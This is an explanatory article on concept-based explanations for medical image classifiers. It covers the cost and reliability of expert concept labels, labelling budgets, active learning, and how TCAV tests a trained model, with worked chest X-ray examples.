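# Concept explanations for medical imaging AI when expert labels are expensive

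## Medical image models and explanations in clinical terms

Hospitals and researchers use artificial intelligence to read chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, endoscopy video and microscope slides. Many of these systems are image classifiers, which take an image and return a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. A radiologist who reports a pleural effusion (fluid between the lungs and the chest wall) can point to the shadow at the base of the lung, but a classifier returns only a number such as 0.91. Explainable AI is the field that tries to provide reasons for such scores. A concept explanation does this by listing the named findings that influenced the score.

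Specialists disagree about how much medicine needs such explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 37 experts whom the European Society for Medical Oncology convened to set requirements for AI biomarkers. The panel listed sound reference data, performance and generalisability as essential, and explainability as recommended. Innani and colleagues think explanations are not always necessary but help in early adoption, high-stakes decisions and regulatory review.

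### From scan to score

A patient has a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. A doctor inserts a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube shows as a thin pale line on a frontal chest X-ray taken afterwards. A classifier gives this X-ray a high pneumothorax score.

The classifier receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) resized each X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels and passed it through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional neural network. Each layer of such a network slides small filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter's pattern occurs at each position. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger arrangements of them. The last of these layers produces one coarse map for each filter, or "channel".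 Averaging each map gives one number per channel, and the 2,048 numbers from ResNet-50 are the X-ray's internal features.

Finally, for each diagnosis, the network multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both the filters and the weights to reduce the difference between these scores and the known diagnoses of many thousands of images. Nobody decides in advance what each feature should represent, and usually none corresponds neatly to something a radiologist would name. Most concept methods try to find clinical meaning in this list of feature values.

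### What AUC measures

Researchers usually grade a classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of diseased patients the model correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0. The classifier in *TextCAVs* reached 0.89 for pleural effusion and 0.73 for atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), so it scored the diseased image higher in about nine out of ten pairs for effusion and just under three out of four for atelectasis.

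AUC depends only on ranking, so a high AUC doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of disease. It also pools all patients, so it can hide poor performance in a subgroup. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a pneumothorax classifier with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test films for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Drains are used to treat pneumothorax, so the classifier did worse on untreated patients, who were the ones in danger.

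The problem persists, though its size is uncertain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But an automatic classifier had supplied the drain labels for their films without pneumothorax. When the team checked five of the images by eye, three labelled "no drain" showed a drain.

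### Three explanations of one X-ray

Suppose the doctor or the developer now asks why the film scored so high for pneumothorax.

A heatmap colours the regions of the image to which the score was most sensitive. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, uses the coarse feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. It calculates how much the pneumothorax score would change if each map grew slightly stronger, weights the map by that amount, adds the weighted maps together and stretches the result over the film. On the example film, the bright patch over the upper chest covers both the edge of the collapsed lung and the drain, so either could be responsible for the score. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* that heatmaps indicate where the model focuses but not what that region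 represents. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that heatmaps can change with the network's architecture and with minor changes to the input.

One can test a heatmap by covering the bright region and checking whether the model's score falls. Innani and colleagues recommend tests of this kind before anyone claims that a region drives a prediction. The test shows whether the region matters, but in our case it would not show whether the model used the lung edge or the tube, because a patch big enough to hide the lung edge would also hide the tube.

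A concept explanation names what influenced the model's output. For the example film, it might report that "chest drain" raised the pneumothorax score strongly and "visible lung edge" hardly at all. A radiologist can dispute that statement, or act on it, without knowing anything about neural networks. However, the method only covers concepts that somebody thought to include, or that an automatic search found and a person could name. The name may also be a poor match for what the model learned. Innani and colleagues warn that a model's concept of "stroma", the supporting tissue around a tumour, can drift away from what pathologists mean by the word.

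Prototype explanations rely on resemblance. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, built a model that estimates the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The explanation amounts to "this looks like that 30-week foetus". For the chest film, a prototype method would show a patch of the film beside a patch from an earlier patient with a pneumothorax. This form is familiar to clinicians, who also reason by comparison, but the viewer still has to work out what the two patches share. If both contain a lung edge with a tube beside it, the viewer can't tell whether the model relied on the lung edge or the drain.

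These types can overlap. Storås and colleagues also tried a method that draws a separate heatmap for each concept. This shows both the concept and where it appears in the image, but gives the reader more pictures to examine.

### Concepts, concept labels and probe sets

A concept is a named visual property that a clinician would recognise in an image. Examples include pleural effusion, spiculation (the spiky margin of some tumours) and the blue-white veil that dermatologists look for in a suspected melanoma. Concepts need not be signs of disease. Storås and colleagues tested an endoscopy model with two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument", and the instrument was worth testing because a sound model should not depend on it. The same finding can be a concept in one system and a diagnosis in another. Pleural effusion is an output of the *TextCAVs* classifier, but it could be a concept in a model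 that diagnoses heart failure.

A concept label records whether a concept is present in an image. It is separate from the diagnosis label, so a dataset can have many diagnosis labels and no concept labels. ChestX-ray14, the public collection used for the pneumothorax classifier above, has 112,120 films labelled for fourteen thoracic conditions but not for chest drains. A radiologist therefore had to add drain labels before anyone could measure the gap.

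A probe set is a collection of images, some with a concept and some without, that researchers use to test whether a trained model responds to the concept. For each test of "polyp", Storås and colleagues used 45 images with polyps and 45 without, and inspected them by hand. They also balanced the number of surgical instruments between the two groups, so that a model reacting to instruments would not appear to react to polyps. Probe sets can therefore be small by machine learning standards, but someone with the right training has to choose the images carefully for each new concept.

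### Explaining a finished model or building a different one

Concept labels can be used either to examine a trained classifier or to train the model itself. Post hoc methods examine an existing classifier. The best known, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), uses a labeled probe set to find a direction in the feature space that represents a concept, then measures how the diagnosis score changes along that direction. Intrinsic methods build the explanation into the model. For example, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts the concepts from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts.

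The choice depends partly on who controls the model. A post hoc method leaves the classifier unchanged, which suits a hospital that already uses the classifier or a company that has validated it. But TCAV needs access to the network's internal features and gradients, which a vendor may not grant. A post hoc explanation is also a separate calculation about the model, and it can be wrong even when the model works well. Innani and colleagues therefore advise readers to evaluate explanations in their own right and not to assume that they reveal the model's true reasoning.

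A CBM uses its concept predictions to calculate the diagnosis, so a user can correct one ("there is no effusion here") and see how the diagnosis changes. But the model has to be trained this way, and *Beyond Explanation* notes that existing frameworks typically assume a full set of concept labels during training. A training set may contain hundreds of thousands of images, compared with tens or hundreds in a probe set.

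### How a vision-language model matches images and text

Radiologists describe images in written reports, and vision-language models make use of these descriptions. The term also covers chatbots that answer questions about an image, but the models relevant here descend from CLIP, a general-purpose model that learned from images and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. An image and a sentence therefore become points in the same space, and a program can measure how close they are.

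Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, trained such a model, CheXzero, on 377,110 chest X-rays and their reports. The model learned to match each X-ray to its report, which pulls the two together in the shared space and pushes the X-ray away from other reports. Nobody had to label any X-ray as showing an effusion, because the reports already mentioned the effusions that radiologists had found.

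The trained model can then look for a finding zero-shot, that is, from a text prompt alone and with no labelled examples. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. For atelectasis, one writes two prompts, "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis", and places both in the shared space together with the film. The program measures the cosine similarity between the film and each prompt, a number between −1 and 1 that grows as the two point in the same direction. If *a* is the similarity to the positive prompt and *b* the similarity to the negative one, the probability of the finding is

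exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

With similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, for instance, the result is 0.55. Even when a film is clearly more similar to the positive prompt, the probability is not far above one half. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the zero-shot probabilities of CheXzero and two similar models clustered around 0.5. This doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the films are ranked, but it makes the raw probability a poor number to show a clinician.

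CheXzero reached an AUC of 0.932 for pleural effusion and averaged 0.889 over five findings, compared with an average of 0.931 for the best model trained on labels. Its results on other findings were less consistent. For pneumothorax in a Spanish dataset, it scored 0.766, while a classifier trained on labelled data scored 0.873. Tiu and colleagues still needed expert labels to calculate these figures, because the only way to know whether a text prompt works is to compare its results with labelled images.

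A vision-language model can report that a film shows a drain, but a different classifier may have reached its diagnosis without using the drain. Innani and colleagues make this point about pathology, where such models mainly describe what is in an image rather than which features drive a particular prediction. Explaining a separate classifier requires connecting the shared space to that classifier's own features.

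### The developer and the clinician

The two main users of an explanation want different things from it. A developer looks for faults in the model as a whole, before or during clinical use.

In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that a classifier could learn to detect the device instead of the disease. They then ranked sentences from radiology reports by how strongly each one, used as a concept, raised the atelectasis score. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 concerned support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the ordinary data.

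The AUC alone could have misled a developer here. The faulty model scored 0.68 for atelectasis on the ordinary test films but 0.81 on test films with the same bias, and a developer's test films often come from the same source as the training films. The experiment was limited because the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for. It also could not show whether the 13 device sentences in the ordinary model reflected a real dependence on tubes or noise in the method.

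A clinician who must quickly decide whether to accept a model's score for one patient's image gets little help from a summary of how the classifier treats atelectasis in general. Storås and colleagues point out that an explanation could even lower a doctor's trust in a correct result, because the model may have reached it from details that a doctor would not use. After collecting the views of five gastroenterologists, they concluded that their explanations were not ready for the clinic but could help developers and researchers. A method that is useful to developers may therefore still fail to help doctors make better decisions, which is the measure of success in the clinic.

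### The scarcest labels

The explanations closest to clinical language usually need the labels that are hardest to get. Heatmaps need only the diagnosis labels used to train the classifier, and prototype models can work with the same labels. Concept explanations normally also need a qualified person to record whether each concept is present in each image. Innani and colleagues describe such labels in pathology as expensive and prone to disagreement between readers, and they blame this for the limited use of TCAV and CBMs. Even labels for chest drains can be hard to get. CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, has none, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) obtained labels for a subset from other researchers and trained a second network to label the rest. That network reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images, and the study discarded every film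 on which its prediction was uncertain. Drains are also among the easier concepts to label. Pedersen and colleagues used drain labels that non-experts had made for 3,709 films, but few people without medical training could label consolidation or a subtle effusion.

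## What it costs to have experts label concepts

Hospitals usually have diagnoses on file. Radiologists write them in reports, pathologists confirm some of them under the microscope, and administrators turn them into billing codes. A developer who wants diagnosis labels therefore pays mainly for extracting them. Concept labels are seldom on file. A pathologist who reports that a mole was a melanoma has no reason to record whether its surface showed grey patterns or white lines, so a dermatologist has to examine the photograph again to label these features.

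Cheap diagnosis labels can be wrong or missing. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, warn that programs which extract labels from radiology reports introduce many inconsistencies and errors. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts a widely used set of lung scans, has confirmed diagnoses for only a limited number of its cases. But when a diagnosis is on file, the developer can label the image at very little cost.

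### Why specialists have to do the work

Some visual properties can be labelled without medical training. For example, people without dermatology training recorded skin tone for one large collection of skin photographs. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) labelled photographs from that collection and another for 48 concepts, most of them terms learned in dermatology training. A plaque, for instance, is a raised lesion more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high. Telling them apart in a flat photograph takes clinical experience, and Daneshjou and colleagues admit that judgements of size remain subjective.

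Creators of ordinary image collections can recruit almost anyone to label them. One well-known set has 11,788 photographs of birds with 312 visual attributes, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote descriptions of the birds. Privacy rules prevent hospitals from simply posting patients' scans there. Before radiologists could label the VinDr-CXR films remotely, one program removed names, birth dates and other identifying data, and another erased text inside the images. Ten people then checked every image by eye. Anyone who downloads the films must still agree not to share them, which rules out passing them to anonymous crowd workers.

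Each image also needs many labels. A diagnosis is one entry, but every SkinCon photograph required a decision on all 48 concepts. The dermatologist ticked only the concepts that were present, about three per image on average, so this took less than 48 times as long, but it still meant keeping the whole list in mind. Marking where a finding is takes even longer, as when the VinDr-CXR radiologists drew a box around each abnormality.

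Adding a concept that was left out of the original labelling requires another round of labelling. VinDr-CXR has 28 labels, but "chest drain" is not one of them. To add it, a developer would have to send the films back to readers, although radiologists have already examined each one at least three times. Older dermatology collections have a similar limitation. PH2 and derm7pt, for example, each cover seven attributes chosen for diagnosing melanoma, so they are little help with a model for eczema.

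### How four teams obtained their labels

For SkinCon, two dermatologists agreed on the list of concepts, and one dermatologist with six years' experience then labelled all the images. Of the 3,690 photographs reviewed from the larger of the two collections, 3,230 were usable, so about one review in eight produced no concept labels.

Nguyen and colleagues used far more expert time on each image. They recruited 17 radiologists, each with at least eight years' experience, to label 18,000 chest X-rays, 15,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Three radiologists independently read each X-ray, for a total of 54,000 readings. For the test X-rays, two more senior radiologists then discussed the disagreements and decided the final labels.

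*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) describes LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 chest CT scans built by seven academic centres and eight companies. Four thoracic radiologists read each scan twice, first alone and then with the other three's anonymous marks in view. They also rated the larger nodules (small round growths in the lung). According to *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks*, up to four radiologists rated each nodule on nine characteristics.

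In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 close-up images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). The labels were for a model that explains its diagnoses through named skin features. The dermatologists knew the correct diagnosis for each image, chose from a prepared list the features that justified it, and marked where those features appeared. One dermatologist annotated the entire set, and the other 13 annotated 200 to 300 lesions each.

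| Dataset | Images | Concepts | Readers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinCon | 3,886 skin photographs | 48 skin descriptors | 1, with others checking a sample |
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 chest CT scans | 9 ratings per nodule | 4, in two rounds |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 chest X-rays | 22 findings and 6 overall labels | 3 for training films, 5 for test films |
| Melanoma annotations of Chanda and colleagues | 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions | 18 melanoma and nevus features | At least 2 per lesion |

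Published figures for how long expert labelling takes and what it costs are very hard to find. Daneshjou et al., Nguyen et al. and Chanda et al. describe their labelling procedures in some detail, but none gives a reading time or a rate of pay. The only compensation Chanda et al. mention is collaborator credit for the clinicians who later tested the model. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) propose a way to train concept models with fewer labels, but acknowledge that someone still has to time annotators to confirm the saving.

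### When readers disagree

Using several readers multiplies the cost of labeling each image, but developers do it because specialists often disagree. LIDC-IDRI contains 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 mm or more. All four radiologists marked only 928 of these (34.7%), even though each had seen the others' marks before giving a final opinion. The readers therefore often disagreed about whether there was a nodule to describe, a judgment that comes before labeling features such as spiculation.

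Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In *Interobserver variability in high-resolution CT of the lungs*, two observers gave the same answer about one uncommon type of nodule in 119 of 126 examinations, or 94%. But they reported it in only 6.5 examinations on average. Two people who gave that many positive answers at random would still agree about 90% of the time, because both would nearly always say "absent". Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

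κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.944 − 0.902) / (1 − 0.902), or about 0.43, close to the study's figure of 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than expected by chance.

The same caution applies to SkinCon. Two more dermatologists independently labelled 956 of its images and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure counts all 48 concepts, it is weak evidence, because a reader who ticked nothing would also match about 45 of the 48 entries on a typical image. In another check, a dermatologist was shown the existing labels on 323 images and agreed with 97.6% of them. This check could reveal wrong labels but not missing ones.

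Some concepts are much harder to agree on than others. In *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, a study of lung tumours, agreement (kappa) was 0.89 for cavitation (a hollow inside the tumour), 0.51 for spiculation and 0.27 for lobulation (a wavy outline). Readers in *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules* agreed 89% of the time on whether a nodule pulled on the lining of the lung, but only 64% on its margin.

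High agreement is possible, though. *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator for differentiating malignant and benign* reports a kappa of 0.77 for lobulation and more than 0.80 for spiculation. The studies had different patients and readers, so we can't tell whether clearer definitions, better training or easier nodules explain the higher agreement. Even in the second study, three radiologists disagreed in 179 cases on whether the density was uniform and had to review those cases together. When they repeated the assessment, they contradicted their own earlier answers in 60, 45 and 32 cases.

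For skin lesions, Chanda and colleagues measured how closely clinicians agreed on which features explained a diagnosis. Their score is twice the number of shared features divided by the total number the two clinicians chose, so two clinicians who each choose two features and share one score 0.5. The average over 5,165 pairs was 0.28. These clinicians, who later tested the model, had to make the diagnosis themselves, whereas the annotators already knew it. Some of the clinicians' disagreement about features may therefore come from disagreement about the diagnosis.

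A team that collects several experts' labels must decide how to combine them. If only one of three radiologists sees atelectasis on a film, a majority vote makes the film negative, while a rule that accepts any positive answer makes it positive. VinDr-CXR suggests that the method can matter a lot. By majority vote, 0.41% of its training films show atelectasis, compared with 2.87% of its test films, where senior radiologists settled disagreements. For interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lung tissue, the figures are 1.01% and 7.37%, yet an enlarged heart is about equally common in both sets. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain these gaps. The labelling procedure may not be the whole reason, since the test patients whose age was known were also younger.

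Chanda and colleagues counted a feature as present if any annotator chose it. One annotator labeled most of the nevus images "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma, and the rule kept this label even when the second annotator disagreed. The label became the model's most common explanation for a nevus, and many clinicians rejected it. A second annotator costs as much as the first, but under this rule they can't remove a mistaken label.

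### The same word on different scales

Labels from different hospitals may not mean the same thing. The Cancer Imaging Archive warns that the five sites that rated LIDC-IDRI nodules used inconsistent systems for spiculation and lobulation in about 100 of the first 399 cases. In March 2010 it also corrected the documentation to say that both scales run from 1 (none) to 5 (marked), contrary to what users had previously been told. A model trained with the spiculation scale reversed could have learned to label smooth nodules as spiculated.

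The files also don't identify radiologists consistently from one scan to the next, so users can't tell whether a particular radiologist habitually gave high ratings. VinDr-CXR makes this check possible by including an anonymous code for each radiologist who read the training X-rays. Such codes cost almost nothing to record.

Researchers then have to convert the ratings into concept labels. Ma and Gilhuijs took the median rating across radiologists and counted a nodule as spiculated or lobulated if the median was 3 or above, but as round or well-defined only if it was 4 or above. Another team could choose different cut-offs and get different labels from the same readings.

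In dermatology, some clinicians describe skin patterns with metaphors and others use plain geometric terms. Chanda and colleagues caution that choosing either vocabulary could alienate clinicians who use the other. They compiled their own list in German, had a panel of dermatologists approve it, and then needed two more dermatologists to approve the English translation.

### A labelling budget

Suppose a developer needs 100 positive images of a concept that appears in 2% of images. This is a reasonable size for a probe set. Daneshjou and colleagues found that the accuracy of their concept activation vectors stopped improving at around 50 positive examples, so 100 would leave some for testing. The calculation is:

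images to screen = positives needed / prevalence = 100 / 0.02 = 5,000

hours = images × readers × seconds per reading / 3,600

At 30 seconds per image, one reader needs about 42 hours to label 5,000 images, and three readers need 125 hours in total. The 30 seconds is an assumption, because the studies above give no measured time. At one minute per image, both totals double. The calculation also assumes that the images are a random sample, that all are usable, and that readers miss nothing. The 5,000 images yield 100 positives on average, so a developer who wants a 95% chance of reaching 100 needs about 5,900 images.

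The prevalence of findings in the VinDr-CXR training films shows that labeling takes rapidly more expert time the rarer the concept is. The hours below again assume 30 seconds per reading.

| Finding | Share of films | Films to screen for 100 positives | Hours, one reader | Hours, three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 4.23% | about 2,400 | 20 | 59 |
| Consolidation | 0.81% | about 12,400 | 103 | 310 |
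| Pneumothorax | 0.39% | about 25,900 | 216 | 647 |

Clavicle fracture appeared on one of the 15,000 training films. At that rate, finding 100 examples by random search would require looking through 1.5 million films.

Labelling several concepts at once is the easiest way to save time. If three readers searched 5,000 images separately for each of 20 concepts, the work would take 2,500 hours. If they look for all 20 concepts together and each extra concept adds three seconds (another assumption), a reading takes 87 seconds and the total is about 363 hours, or 18 per concept. But this gives 100 positives only for concepts found in at least 2% of the images. The SkinCon team labelled 3,230 photographs from the larger collection and had fewer than 50 examples of 26 of the 48 concepts. There were 2,139 images with erythema (redness) but only five with an abscess. Daneshjou and colleagues left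 those 26 concepts out of their experiments with concept vectors.

A developer can also save time by having one reader screen every image and two others check only the possible positives. If the first reader flags 150 of 5,000 images, the extra checks take 2.5 hours, and the total falls from 125 hours to about 44. But nobody catches the positives that the first reader misses.

Searching reports saves much more when radiologists routinely mention the concept. Suppose that 80% of films whose reports mention the finding actually show it. A reader would then need to check only 125 films to get 100 positives, which takes about an hour, or three hours for three readers. A film whose report doesn't mention the finding may still show it, so the negatives need checking too. Checking 100 of them would bring the three-reader total to just under six hours. The 80% is an assumption that a developer should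 first test on a small sample. The films found this way will also tend to be obvious cases that the radiologist thought worth reporting. Searching doesn't help with skin photographs that have no written description, or with a property such as lobulation if the hospital's radiologists rarely mention it.

These totals are for a probe set. Labeling concepts on every training image would take more expert time. At 30 seconds each, the 54,000 independent readings for VinDr-CXR would have taken 450 hours, and drawing boxes probably made the actual time longer.

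### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by using a partly trained model to help choose which images experts label. Experts label a small batch, the developer trains a model on it, and a selection rule picks the next batch from the unlabelled images. A common rule, margin sampling, picks the images for which the model's two highest class scores are closest. The cycle repeats until the model is accurate enough.

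The best selection rule varies between datasets, and a developer normally finds out which one worked only after paying for the labels. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, introduce a tool called ALDA that tries to predict this from a pilot. It fits the following curve to the early results of each rule:

A = A_max × [1 − (1 − δ)^((B/b + α)^β)]

*A* is the model's accuracy after *B* labels, bought in batches of *b*. *A_max* is the highest accuracy the rule is likely to reach, δ controls the gain per batch, α allows for a head start from the first labels, and β controls how quickly the gains shrink. If *A_max* is below the target accuracy, ALDA rejects the rule. Otherwise, it calculates how many labels the rule needs to reach the target. Among rules within 5% of the lowest cost, it picks the one whose cost varies least if the target changes.

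Machnio and colleagues compared nine selection rules, including random selection, on four datasets. They report savings of up to 82%, but that figure is relative to the most expensive rule that still reached the target. Few developers would choose that rule on purpose, so ALDA's saving over random selection is a better guide.

| Dataset | Labels with ALDA's choice | Labels with random selection | Saving over random | Saving over the costliest workable rule |
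|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | 435 | 684 | 36% | 82% |
| Brain tumour MRI | 895 | 1,800 | 50% | 71% |
| Skin lesions | 1,715 | 4,151 | 59% | 65% |
| Breast ultrasound | 209 | 265 | 21% | 34% |

The label counts are estimates from curves fitted to a 30% pilot, and the pilot could use up much of the saving. Machnio and colleagues describe the pilot as part of the intended budget, but in their experiments the percentage seems to refer to the entire pool of training images. For fetal ultrasound, 30% of the pool is about 2,100 images, nearly five times as many as ALDA's chosen rule needed to reach the target. The brain tumour pilot would also use more labels than were needed to reach the target. A developer with a small budget might do better to skip the comparison and use a rule that performed reasonably well on all four datasets, such as margin sampling.

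The experiments also used one label per image, such as the type of tumour, and it is uncertain whether the savings apply to concepts. With 20 concepts, an image that helps the model a lot with spiculation may not help it at all with cavitation. Active learning is also harder for rare concepts, because a model that has seen only two or three positive examples is bad at selecting the next image to label. The developer also needs a separate test set with expert labels. Active learning should not choose those images, because it would favour cases that are difficult for the model and misrepresent the model's accuracy on ordinary patients.

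## Testing a trained model with labelled example images

A hundred labelled images can be enough to test an existing diagnostic model with TCAV, though they are far too few to train one. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which estimates whether a classifier's output for a diagnosis would rise if its internal features shifted slightly towards a chosen concept. The developer can choose concepts that nobody considered when building the classifier.

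### From example images to a direction

The developer chooses a concept, such as "chest drain", and collects a probe set of films with drains and comparison films without them. (TextCAVs replace these images with a written description.) Kim and colleagues usually chose random images for comparison, and in one experiment with everyday objects they used only 30 pictures per concept.

The method treats a concept as either present or absent. The survey *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) objects that many clinical concepts, such as the texture or shape of a structure, need a continuous scale. It describes an extension, regression concept vectors, that handles graded measurements. A developer could try this with the spiculation ratings in LIDC-IDRI, if the sites had all used the scale in the same way.

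Next, the developer runs every probe image through the classifier and records the features at one layer. Write *f*(*x*) for the list of features that image *x* produces. A simple linear classifier then looks for a list of weights *v* and a constant *b* such that

*v* · *f*(*x*) + *b* > 0 for films with a drain, and *v* · *f*(*x*) + *b* < 0 for films without one.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the films with drains.

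Suppose the layer had only two features, and films showing drains were clustered around (5, 4) and the other films around (1, 1). The best boundary bisects the line between the cluster centres at a right angle, so the CAV points from (1, 1) towards (5, 4), along (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). With *b* = −3.9, a film at (5, 4) scores 2.5 and a film at (1, 1) scores −2.5.

### From a direction to a TCAV score

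The CAV describes how the network represents drains, but the network might represent them and still ignore them when it scores pneumothorax. To find out, the developer takes a separate group of films that all have the diagnosis. These need no concept labels. Let *h* be the part of the network that turns the chosen layer's features into the raw pneumothorax output, before the conversion to a score between 0 and 1. The directional derivative is the rate at which this output changes as the features move along the CAV:

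*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient, ∇*h*, lists how fast the output rises as each feature increases. The same software that trains networks can calculate it. For five invented pneumothorax films and the CAV (0.8, 0.6), the results might be:

| Film | Gradient | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.52 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.18 |
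| 3 | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.10 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.32 |
| 5 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.04 |

The TCAV score is the share of films with a positive derivative:

TCAV = (number of class images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of class images) = 4/5 = 0.8.

Film 5 counts as much as film 1, although its derivative is only one-thirteenth as large. A score of 0.8 means that a small step towards "drain" would raise the output for 80% of the films. It does not mean that drains account for 80% of the diagnosis, or that any of the five films contains a drain.

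The TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 when it is computed on the averaged features at the end of a ResNet-50. The model multiplies these 2,048 features by fixed weights, so the gradient is the same for every film. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024, *Explaining Explainability*) therefore avoid any layer followed only by linear steps.

### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier produces a direction from any two sets of images, even two random ones. A late layer of ResNet-50 with 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 positions has 131,072 features. With that many features and only 100 probe images, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, however the images are labelled.

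Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each with a new random comparison set. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the score expected of a meaningless direction that raises the output about as often as it lowers it. In one network, this test removed CAVs that had linked a dotted texture to zebras. Nicolson and colleagues repeat the procedure 30 times and compare the scores with those of CAVs made only from random images.

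These repetitions change the comparison images but keep the same concept images, so a significant result is good evidence that the score isn't due to a lucky choice of comparison images. The score could still come from some other property that all the concept images share.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could check its scores independently. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 online workers used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

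### Grading diabetic retinopathy

For its medical test, the original paper used a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades ran from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Kim and colleagues tested the model with concepts that doctors use for grading, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. They consulted a medical expert about the results but do not say who labelled the concept images.

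For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the relevant concepts and low for one that plays no part in the diagnosis. For level 1, however, the concept HMA, which the paper describes as aneurysms, had a relatively high score even though it is more typical of level 2. The model also often graded level 1 patients as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

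Kim and colleagues treat the TCAV result as consistent with the grading error, but it does not fully explain the error. A high score for level 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the *level 1* output, which would not by itself make the model assign level 2. To explain the error, one would also need to know how much the same step raises the level 2 output on those images. The team did not retrain the model to see whether the doctor's suggestion would help. TCAV did at least identify a specific possible cause of the wrong grades that a doctor could discuss.

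Laser scars, like chest drains, are traces of treatment, so a model that depends on them could also fail in untreated patients.

### Probe images that differ in more than the concept

Suppose the films with drains come from one hospital's intensive care unit, which uses a portable X-ray machine, and the comparison films come from another hospital's outpatient clinic. The linear classifier will use whatever separates the groups best, which may be the sharpness of the image or the lettering in the corner. The vector labelled "chest drain" would then mostly represent the portable machine. The classifier would still be very accurate on new films from the same two places, and the vector would probably pass the t-test because every repetition would use the same intensive care films. If the diagnostic model relied on the type of machine, TCAV would wrongly attribute that influence to the drains.

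The developer can fix this problem by collecting films with and without drains from each hospital and each machine, much as Storås and colleagues balanced surgical instruments across their polyp images. They can also fit the CAV on one hospital's films and test it on the other's.

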